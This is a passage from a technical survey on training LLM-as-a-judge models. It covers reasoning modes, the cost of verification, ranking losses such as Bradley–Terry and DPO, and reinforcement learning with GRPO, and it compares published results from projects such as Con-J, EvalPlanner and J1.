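| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5× |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5× |

Thinking raised the average by 10.5 points. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times the original computation. Thinking also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the answers were swapped, its verdict stayed the same in 91% of cases, up from 83%.

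On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric without thinking reached 95.3%, well above what thinking achieved. Judging safety mostly means applying a policy, so a model gains more from seeing the policy than from reasoning at length without it. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking, so written reasoning can't make up for a model that is too weak to judge.

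In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Thinking helped most in mathematics and code, where judging means checking intermediate steps. It did little for questions of knowledge or safety, and sometimes made the judge worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. It also used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the dataset. Jayarao and colleagues report smaller multiples, probably because they also count the computation for reading the prompt, which is much the same with or without thinking.

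These results suggest turning thinking on only for the pairs that need it. The 2026 study trained a small network to make that choice from the question and the two answers. On data like the network's training set, this approach matched or beat the accuracy of thinking on every pair, with about half the computation.

*Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests models that judge answers about images, found that thinking helped small models more than large ones, and helped more with verifiable reasoning than with open-ended writing. Both findings suggest that a large model would benefit little from thinking when it judges philosophy.

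Cooper and colleagues found roughly this on LMCA in 2025. They compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking, including the two Claude models mentioned earlier. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. No change was larger than 0.015, while the margins of error were around 0.02.

But in this comparison, models with thinking turned off still wrote an analysis before giving their ratings, so the result shows only that longer reasoning added little to a short written check. The small test of Qwen 3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 described in the previous section did compare written reasoning with an immediate score, and writing the reasoning first reduced both models' error.

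Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated the critique about Aunt Dahlia as strong even though it wrote out a check of each dimension of the rubric. It noted that the first premise only describes what someone believes, which is why the critique is wrong, but then argued that the premise "smuggles in normative content" anyway. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Adding examples to the prompt made models more thorough and prevented some of these mistakes.

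In the Netflix problem, the judge could recompute a number and see that it differed. An argument about "is" and "ought" has nothing to recompute, so the judge can write a check that only rephrases the critique's claim, then approve it. For philosophical arguments, writing out checks probably helps only if the judge has learned what a real check looks like. Nobody has yet collected a large set of good examples to teach it, and the reference method doesn't transfer easily because philosophy has no answer key for choosing the reference solution.

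### The cost of checking

The results for GenRM-CoT compare it with other methods on the same number of solutions. This leaves out the cost of the checks, which can be far greater than the cost of the solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether the same computation would be better spent on more solutions and a majority vote. When one model both solves and checks, the cost is proportional to

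*C* = *S*(1 + *tV*)

where *S* is the number of solutions, *V* is the number of checks per solution, and *t* is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their trained judges wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions, so *t* was 2. Sampling 16 solutions and checking each one 32 times then costs 16 × 65 = 1,040 units, enough to sample 1,040 solutions without any checks.

Singhi and colleagues found that, with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the generative judge matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but needed eight times as much computation once the checks were counted. They found the same pattern with other models and tests.

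| Model and test | Computation to match voting | Largest gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The first three rows use judges trained on checks written by GPT-4o, and the last two use the model itself as the judge, without further training. The exact gains are uncertain because the tests were small: a 3.8% gain on the 128 MATH problems is about five problems. But in every row, the judge needed more compute than voting to reach the same accuracy.

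Checking solutions with a judge helps when adding more solutions to the vote no longer improves accuracy, which happened at around 128 solutions on MATH, or when the problems are so hard that right answers are too rare to win a vote. On the hardest MATH problems, the judge's relative gain over voting was up to 30%. A trained Llama 3.1 8B judge needed up to 16 times less computation than the untrained model to reach the same accuracy.

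A team that uses a generative judge has to divide its computation between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, Singhi and colleagues estimated that the best number of solutions grows as *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39, where *C* is the total computation. With ten times the computation, the team should sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

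Singhi and colleagues compared generative judges only with voting, which can't be used for proofs or philosophical arguments. For those, the alternative that uses less compute is a direct scorer, and a generative judge would have to be accurate enough to justify the extra compute.

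## Training on ranked examples collected in advance

Two raters may use a scale from 0 to 1 differently and still agree on which of two arguments is better. Training on ranked examples relies on such comparisons. Developers can use ranked pieces of reasoning to teach a direct scorer to give the better piece a higher score. They can also rank a generative judge's own written judgments and train it to write more judgments like the better ones.

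In the pencil problem, a ranked pair of traces would put the correct trace above the one whose two errors cancel. A ranked pair of judgments would concern only the flawed trace, and would put a judgment that identifies "46 pencils" as false above one that approves the trace. In offline training, developers collect all such pairs before training starts and don't change them afterwards.

### Turning a ranking into a loss

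The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that each trace has a hidden quality *r*, and that raters prefer trace A to trace B with probability

*p*(A beats B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

This is softmax applied to two items. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*_A) shows that only the difference between the two qualities matters:

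*p*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of

loss = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

where *r*⁺ is the score of the better trace and *r*⁻ is the score of the worse one. If the scorer gives them 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If it gives them 1 and 2, the loss is 1.31, and a tie costs 0.69. The size of each correction equals the probability that the scorer assigns to the wrong order, so training concentrates on the pairs that the scorer gets wrong. Once the better trace is five points ahead, the correction is only 0.007.

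Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat two scoring functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the problem. A scorer trained only on pairs of traces for the same problem can be good at best-of-N, but its scores may not be comparable between problems. A developer also can't assume that any particular score marks an acceptable answer.

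The loss also doesn't depend on how much better one trace is than the other. A pair of LMCA critiques that an expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 counts as much as a pair rated 1.0 and 0.05. Developers who have graded ratings could correct this by weighting each pair's loss by the difference in ratings, as the ranking error does.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best trace, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

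*p*(1 beats 2 beats … beats *K*) = Πₖ [exp(*r*ₖ) / Σ_{*j*≥*k*} exp(*r*ⱼ)]

loss = −Σₖ log[exp(*r*ₖ) / Σ_{*j*≥*k*} exp(*r*ⱼ)]

Suppose the scorer gives three traces scores of 2, 1 and 0, matching the raters' order. The first choice has a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. With two traces, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If the raters have identified only the best trace in a group, developers can compute the loss from the first choice alone.

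### A scorer trained on damaged reasoning

TraceLift-Groups contains sound and damaged traces for the same problems, so it suits either kind of ranking loss. Han and colleagues used pairs. At each training step, their scorer separately reads one sound trace and four damaged ones from the same group. It receives the problem and the reasoning but not the final answer or finished code, so it cannot simply look up whether the result was right. The model that labelled the training traces did receive the answers and code.

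The scorer has six outputs, or "heads", which are small layers added to the language model. Five of them predict labels on the rubric:

| Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the problem | Understanding of the task |
| Choice of strategy | Quality of the plan |
| Coherence of the steps | Coherence of the steps |
| Correct calculation | Support for the final code |
| Support for the answer | Not giving away the finished code |

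Each rubric head assigns probabilities to five labels, from 0 to 4. The labels come from a model's ratings on a scale of 0 to 10, which Han and colleagues cut into five equal bands, so a rating of 7.5 becomes a 3. The loss for these heads is the average cross-entropy:

*L*_dim = −(1/5) Σₖ log *p*ₖ(correct label)

Each head's score is its mean label divided by 4, and a weighted average of the five scores gives *s*_dim.

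The sixth head predicts the overall rating directly, as a number *s*_total between 0 and 1. Its loss, *L*_total, is a Huber loss, which equals half the squared error up to a threshold and grows more slowly beyond it. Han and colleagues set the threshold to 1. Since no error on this scale can exceed 1, the loss here is simply half the squared error. The scorer's final score is the average of the two results, and the ranking term applies Bradley–Terry to it:

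*s* = 0.5 *s*_dim + 0.5 *s*_total

*L*_rank = −log σ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)

*L* = *L*_dim + 0.5 *L*_total + 0.7 *L*_rank

Bradley–Terry normally allows scores of any size, so the loss can get as close to zero as training will take it. Here the scores can differ by at most 1, which keeps the ranking term above about 0.31:

| Sound trace | Damaged trace | Ranking term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
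| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.31 |

The floor does no harm, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't affect training. The slope matters more, because with scores of 1 and 0 the correction is still 0.27, more than half of the 0.5 it would be for a tie. The ranking term therefore keeps pushing the scores of two traces apart long after they are in the right order, even if the damage is slight and the scores should be close. The other two terms limit this by pulling each score back towards its label. Multiplying the difference by 10 before applying σ would also help. The pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would then have a loss of only 0.13, and the push would weaken sooner.

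Han and colleagues tested the scorer directly, but only on mathematics. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was near-perfect, and it gave the sound trace the highest score in 96.3% of 299 groups. Sound traces scored 0.93 on average and damaged ones 0.27. Arithmetic slips were the hardest damage to detect, perhaps because a slip may change only a number or two, but the scorer still detected them in 97.8% of pairs. The rubric heads were less precise, choosing the exact label about two thirds of the time.

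These results have the weakness described earlier, because the same procedure damaged both the training and test traces. It is also unclear how much the ranking term contributed, because Han and colleagues' ablations remove components one at a time from the training reward that uses the scorer's output and leave the scorer's own loss unchanged.

### Direct preference optimisation

A generative judge needs a different kind of training, because the aim is to make one written judgment more likely than another. Developers could train a reward model on ranked judgments and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, replaces both stages with a single loss. Its derivation starts from the goal that reinforcement learning would pursue:

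maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text that the model writes, and *r* is the reward. The model in training gives the text a probability of π(*y*|*x*), and a frozen copy from before training gives it π_ref(*y*|*x*). The second term penalises the model for moving away from the copy, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model for this goal has a known form:

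π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both texts answer the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute:

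loss = −log σ(*β* log[π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* log[π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)])

For a judge, *x* contains the problem and the reasoning to assess, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the better and worse judgments. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If the better judgment becomes twice as likely and the worse one a quarter as likely, the loss falls only to 0.59 with *β* at 0.1, a common setting for judges. To reach 0.31, the probability of the better judgment relative to the worse one would have to grow about 22,000-fold, which is only about 5% per token for judgments of 200 tokens.

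DPO can make the better judgment less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two judgments and still improves if the worse one's probability falls faster. Many developers therefore add a little supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the better judgment. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge trained with and without this addition. Without it, accuracy in mathematics fell from 85.0% to 81.3%, and correct judgments on the test set became less likely than before training. Accuracy in creative writing and code barely changed.

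### Building pairs of judgments

To build ranked pairs of judgments, developers usually take two answers, one of which is known to be better, and sample several judgments of them from a model. They then pair a judgment that picked the better answer with one that picked the worse answer. No one has to write or read a judgment. Developers can learn which answer is better from an answer key or from an expert's ratings. With LMCA, they could use the existing ratings to train a judge to write about philosophical arguments, without asking experts to write explanations.

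Sampling produces no pair when all the verdicts agree. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its judgments are independent, all eight samples will be right in 43% of cases. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 92%. A real judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same two answers, so its verdicts all agree more often than this. Sampling therefore yields fewer pairs as the judge improves, and it yields none from the examples the judge always gets wrong, which it could learn the most from.

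One solution is to tell the model which verdict to defend. Ye and colleagues prompt it for a rationale twice, once with the right verdict and once with the wrong one. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) train a second model, called a critic, to write the opposing argument. When the judge reaches the right verdict, the critic argues for the wrong one, and vice versa, so every example yields a pair.

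The judge may learn to avoid the critic's writing style instead of its mistakes, because if the judge is right 80% of the time, the critic will have written the worse judgment in 80% of the pairs. Huang and colleagues train both models on the same 707 examples, which should make their styles similar. In their tests, training on pairs made with the critic's help worked better than training on pairs from sampling alone.

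Other projects handle one-sided sets differently. *J4R* (2025) samples 20 judgments from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and when all the verdicts agree, it keeps the example but trains the judge to give only a verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) discards sets in which every verdict is wrong. *FairJudge* (2026) ranks judgments by which model wrote them, preferring a stronger model's judgment to one from the judge itself or a weaker model. This always gives a ranked pair, but it also teaches the judge to copy the stronger model's mistakes.

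*JURIST* (2026), a project on judging code, tries DPO alongside several alternatives, including Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO learns from single judgments marked as good or bad instead of pairs, so it could use sets whose judgments are all good or all bad. ORPO still needs pairs but doesn't need the frozen copy of the model that DPO uses.

### Ranking compared with imitation and scalar scores

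Ye and colleagues built a judge called Con-J, short for "contrastive judgments", and compared the main methods on the same data. They started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used about 120,000 human comparisons of answers in creative writing, 50,000 in mathematics and 50,000 in code. For each comparison, they sampled eight judgments and added a pair with hints. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer. The scalar scorer is a direct scorer trained on the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

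| Training method | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on right judgments | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Scalar scorer | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Con-J giving only a verdict | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |

Training a judge to imitate right judgments added less than two points in each subject, while training it on ranked judgments added between 8 and 22. Ye and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Right and wrong judgments use much the same phrases, such as "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better". A judge that only imitates can learn the phrase without learning when it applies, but ranked pairs also show it cases where the phrase is wrong.

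Con-J's advantage over the scalar scorer is much smaller, and it is statistically significant only in creative writing. Con-J was about as accurate when it gave only a verdict as when it also wrote out its reasons. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that written analysis helped GenPRM a lot. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in their data often already include the working, so the judge has less to add.

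Giving reasons did make the judge harder to mislead. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues added a redundant summary to every preferred answer in the training data, so that the judge could learn to favour long answers. On unaltered test pairs where the better answer was shorter than the other or the same length, Con-J was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the version that gave only a verdict.

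Think-J's offline version also starts with supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues chose 707 difficult and varied comparisons and had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, judge them. They kept only R1's closing explanation of each judgment, not the long reasoning before it. They then built pairs with the critic and trained on them with a combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench for two small models trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, a public set of human comparisons, and lists the reasoning category separately.

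| Training method | Llama 3 8B, all | Llama 3 8B, reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B, all | Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 63.4% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on right judgments | 74.8% | 62.6% | 79.8% | 76.1% |
| Scalar scorer | 83.9% | 91.8% | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| Ranked judgments, sampling only | 81.2% | 70.1% | 81.7% | 76.2% |
| Ranked judgments, with critic | 83.2% | 77.2% | 83.3% | 80.5% |

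Training on ranked judgments again did better than imitation. The Qwen figures for supervised fine-tuning may be unreliable, because *Think-J* lists exactly the same numbers for a different method, possibly by mistake. Neither written judgments nor scalar scorers were clearly better. On reasoning questions, the scalar scorer led by 15 points with Llama and trailed by 19 with Qwen. The two scalar scorers learned from the same data but differ by 30 points on those questions, so the base model and the details of training may matter as much as the choice between scores and written judgments.

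SFR-Judge used the most data of these projects, about 680,000 ranked pairs. Salesforce AI Research released it in three sizes, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The judges can compare two answers, rate one answer from 1 to 5, or decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes three kinds of training pair: written critiques with a verdict, verdicts alone, and a task called response deduction, in which the model deduces the original answer from a judgment of it.

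*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the SFR-Judge models on 13 benchmarks, seven of them pairwise. They had the best overall results among the models compared, and even the smallest outperformed GPT-4o on the pairwise benchmarks. But comparing finished judges can't separate the effect of training on ranked judgments from the effect of the amount and variety of the data.

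EvalPlanner, from Meta, gets similar results with much less data by dividing each judgment into a plan, its execution and a verdict. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model write the plan from the question alone. For a request to extract two facts from a passage, the plan might be to check that the answer includes both facts, that they match the passage and that the answer adds nothing else. The model then sees the two answers and follows the plan to compare them.

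Saha and colleagues made ranked pairs of answers without human comparisons. For mathematics, they sampled solutions and ranked those with the right final answer above those with a wrong one. For general requests, they used a model to alter the request slightly and ranked a response to the altered version below a response to the original. This gave about 22,000 pairs. For each pair, they sampled five plans and eight executions per plan. They reversed the order of the answers in half the executions to make the judge less sensitive to position.

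A smaller test of the method used 2,500 mathematics problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 84.0% on RewardBench before training. Training it to give only a verdict raised the score to 86.2%, and supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments raised it to 86.8%. Adding DPO raised it to 90.5%, so most of the gain came from the ranked pairs.

With all the data, EvalPlanner reached 93.9%, compared with 92.7% for the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge. The difference in data is probably smaller than the difference in totals, because each of EvalPlanner's 22,000 pairs of answers can yield many pairs of judgments. The gain didn't carry over reliably to JudgeBench, where the answers are harder to tell apart. Position-consistent accuracy there rose only from 50.3% to 50.9% for the Llama 3.1 version, although a version built on Llama 3.3 improved from 48.6% to 56.6%.

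It is less clear whether DPO improves the plans. In the paper's formula, the better and worse judgments in a pair share the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the DPO loss, and the loss directly corrects only the execution and verdict. Supervised fine-tuning on judgments with right verdicts does train the plans, but it can't give the judge examples of bad plans to avoid.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

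All four projects check verdicts against labels but don't check the reasoning. When a judgment is right by luck, DPO makes its faulty reasoning more likely along with the verdict. DPO can also make good reasoning less likely, if a judgment analyses both answers well but ends with the wrong verdict.

One of Con-J's judgments shows the problem. The question was how many metres a day soldiers must average over the last two days to finish laying a 2,000-metre line, after averaging 350 metres a day for the first three. Con-J chose the correct answer, 475 metres, over an incorrect answer of 700. But its explanation described the incorrect answer as "straightforward and accurate", and the only advantages it listed for the correct one were that it was slightly simpler and had the correct result. As a training example, this judgment would still count as a success because Con-J chose the correct answer.

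Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate Con-J's reasons at six points in training, from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs. The reasons became more accurate as training went on, but less consistent with the verdicts. When people rated a sample of judgments, accuracy likewise rose from 2.95 to 3.47 on a five-point scale, while consistency fell from 2.91 to 2.87 on a three-point scale. The fall in consistency is small, but its direction makes sense because the training labels apply only to the verdict.

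When Con-J's reasons didn't clearly support its verdict, the verdict was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. Developers could treat this inconsistency as a warning and have a person check those cases.

Checking the reasons before training also seems to improve the verdicts. In a small experiment, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the better judgment in each pair, then made two training sets of 3,181 pairs, one with high-quality reasons and the other with weaker ones. The judge trained on high-quality reasons was right 67.6% of the time, and the other 64.3%. *Judging the Justification* takes this idea further by building its pairs from a total score, to train the justification as well as the decision.

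The reasons behind a judgment are harder to check for philosophical arguments, which offer nothing to recompute. A judgment that prefers the sound critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia because of the critique's more confident tone would pass a check of the verdict alone. A second model would need the skill that the judge is supposed to learn in order to notice the bad explanation.

### Pairs that go out of date

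Offline pairs show the mistakes a model made before training. As the judge learns, it stops making some of them and may start making others, but the pairs stay the same. Much of DPO training can then go toward making unlikely judgments even less likely, while nothing corrects the judge's new errors. Pairs written by another model have this problem from the start, since the judge might never have written those judgments.

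Developers can reduce the problem by training in rounds and having the updated judge write new pairs for each round. Saha and colleagues tested this with EvalPlanner on RewardBench.

| DPO training | Pairs of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 5,000 | 92.3% |
| One round | 22,000 | 92.5% |
| Two rounds, with new judgments for the second | 5,000, then 17,000 | 93.9% |

Training on more than four times as much data added only 0.2 points when the original model wrote all the judgments. When the improved judge wrote the judgments for the additional data, the gain was 1.6 points. This is good evidence that fresh judgments help, although the second version was also trained in two separate rounds, which may account for some of the difference.

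*Think-J*'s results are less encouraging. Over three rounds on HelpSteer2-Preference, the Llama judge's accuracy went from 83.2% to 82.5% and back to 83.2%. On HH-RLHF, a noisier set of human comparisons, it rose from 77.3% to 78.9%. Each new round also requires many new judgments before training can resume. EvalPlanner's second round required roughly 670,000, at 40 for each pair of answers.

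## Training a judge by reinforcement learning

EvalPlanner improved when an updated judge wrote new judgments for the second round of training. Reinforcement learning extends this idea by having the judge write new judgments throughout training and rewarding each one based on its verdict. This online training lets the judge learn from its current mistakes instead of those it made before training began.

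### Giving the judge a reward that a program can check

A program can check whether a judge picked the better of two essays if developers already know which is better, even though it can't measure how good an essay is. Developers therefore start by building pairs in which they know the better response. For EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues paired right and wrong solutions in mathematics. Where no answer key exists, they paired an answer to the original request with an answer to an altered version of it. In code, developers can pair a program that passes its tests with one that fails.

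The judge reads two answers, writes free-form reasoning and picks one. It gets a reward of 1 for the right pick and 0 for the wrong one, so nobody has to supply examples of good judgments.

Like offline training on verdicts, this reward reinforces the reasoning behind lucky guesses. However, judgments that find the real error earn the reward more often than guesses do, so training favours them on average. The labels can also be wrong, since an answer to an altered request is sometimes the better one.

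### Group relative policy optimisation, step by step

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second model to predict the reward, and reinforce outputs that score higher than predicted. GRPO drops the second model and compares the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt.

Suppose a judge sees a pair in which trace A is better. It writes four judgments, of which only the first picks A. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each judgment's advantage is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

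*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

| Judgment | Picks | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | B | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | B | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token of the first judgment more likely and every token of the other three less likely. For each token, let *g* be its new probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote the sample. The method maximises the average over all tokens of

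min(*g* · *A*, clip(*g*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*)

The clip function keeps *g* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. If ε is 0.2 and a token in the first judgment had a probability of 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 doesn't increase the objective any further. The same is true of lowering the probability of a token in a wrong judgment below 80% of its old value. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model, as DPO does.

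GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so it doesn't single out the sentences that led to the right verdict. The judge also learns nothing from a pair when all its verdicts agree, because every reward then equals the mean. *JURIST* calculates the strength of the training signal as √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's chance of being right about a pair. The strength is 0.5 when the judge is right half the time, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. It is zero for pairs the judge always gets wrong, so the judge can't learn from them. The same limit applies when developers sample ranked judgments for DPO.

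### J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with GRPO on the 22,000 pairs that Saha and colleagues had made for EvalPlanner. About 17,000 of the pairs come from real users' requests and 5,000 from MATH. The judges started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and wrote five judgments for each prompt.

The judges began to list criteria, write a reference answer and recheck the two answers before deciding, although the prompt had already suggested listing criteria and writing a reference answer. Their reasoning settled at around 500 tokens. Neither penalizing wrong verdicts nor adding a reward for following the output format helped overall.

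To reduce the effect of answer order, Whitehouse and colleagues put each pair of answers into the training batch twice, once in each order. In one version, they also gave the judge a reward of 1 only if it was right in both orders. They then used the same pairs to train a pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. This judge receives the reward if it gives the better answer the higher score, so no one has to decide what score each answer deserves.

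The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter judges did on two benchmarks. The last column gives the share of PPE Correctness pairs on which a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, or a pointwise judge gave both answers the same score.

| Version | PPE Correctness, position-consistent | JudgeBench, position-consistent | Changed verdicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
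| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2% | 32.3% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, one order per pair | 38.3% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, both orders | 39.1% | 42.0% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 45.4% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9% | 46.3% | 25.1% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 57.7% | 9.4% |

The stricter reward clearly made the pairwise judge more consistent, but lowered its ordinary accuracy on PPE Correctness by less than a point. J1's main scores still come from the version with both orders and the ordinary reward.

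The pointwise judge's large lead here is on a measure that favours it, because only a pairwise judge has to be right twice. On ordinary accuracy for PPE Correctness, the pairwise judge leads by 59.2% to 53.8%, and at 70 billion parameters by 72.9% to 65.0%. The pointwise judge does worse partly because of ties, which averaging removes. With 32 judgments per answer, the large pointwise judge reached 74.8%, slightly above the 73.7% of the pairwise judge with 32 votes. A developer who can run only one judgment should therefore compare answers in pairs, while one who can run many can get usable scores from the pointwise judge without losing accuracy.

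### Online against offline training

J1 and EvalPlanner were trained on the same pairs, so comparing them is the cleanest test so far of online against offline training. EvalPlanner used supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of DPO. Scores on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are position-consistent accuracy. FollowBenchEval is a small test of whether answers obey detailed instructions, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors and ignores style.

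| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 55.5% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 53.0% | 59.2% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 83.0% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.1% | 73.4% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 30.2% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3% | 48.3% | 65.4% | 69.3% |

At 8 billion parameters, the judge trained online beat EvalPlanner on every benchmark. EvalPlanner scored slightly below the untrained Llama model on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, so offline training had taught it little that carried over to hard pairs. At 70 billion parameters, the gap was much smaller, and EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench. The online judge led by about 12 pairs on JudgeBench and 8 on FollowBenchEval. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness is more reliable because that benchmark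 has 12,700 pairs.

The two recipes also differ in ways unrelated to online training. J1's training included every pair in both orders, but the small J1 still beat EvalPlanner by more than five points on PPE Correctness and six on JudgeBench when trained on only one order. EvalPlanner is prompted to plan before judging, and J1 did about equally well with a similar prompt. Online training therefore does seem to help small judges. Its advantage is modest for large judges, where a team that already has a working DPO pipeline wouldn't lose much by keeping it.

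### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

Reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning more easily than it beats DPO. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then tested the models on 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. The 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 59.8 before training to 68.0 with supervised fine-tuning and 75.1 with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.6 to 66.1 with supervised fine-tuning and 72.1 with GRPO.

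Their judge scores both answers from 1 to 10. The reward adds 1 for correct formatting, 2 for ranking the answers in the right order, up to 1 for scores close to the labels, and 0.2 if the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the labels. It subtracts 1.5 for the wrong order. If the labels are 8 and 5, a judge that answers 7 and 5 gets 3.6, and one that answers 5 and 6 gets −0.5. Without the rewards for close scores and wide gaps, the F1 score fell to 70.4. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning also lowered it, to 71.3.

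Chen and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning helps least where judging takes the most reasoning, and that reinforcement learning helps most there. Their data fit this claim but cover only five categories of question, so the trend could easily be due to chance.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a different skill. Its judges rate from 1 to 5 how much an answer reads like a native speaker's writing, in 47 language varieties. The table shows how often the judges' ratings put two answers in the same order as people did, or tied them when people did.

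| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 58.8% | 61.1% |

The supervised judges learned to give ratings without reasoning, while the GRPO judges wrote their reasoning first, so the table can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of writing out reasoning. Supervised training also harmed later GRPO training, because these judges tended to copy the prompt's placeholder, "Your analysis and reasoning here", instead of writing an analysis.

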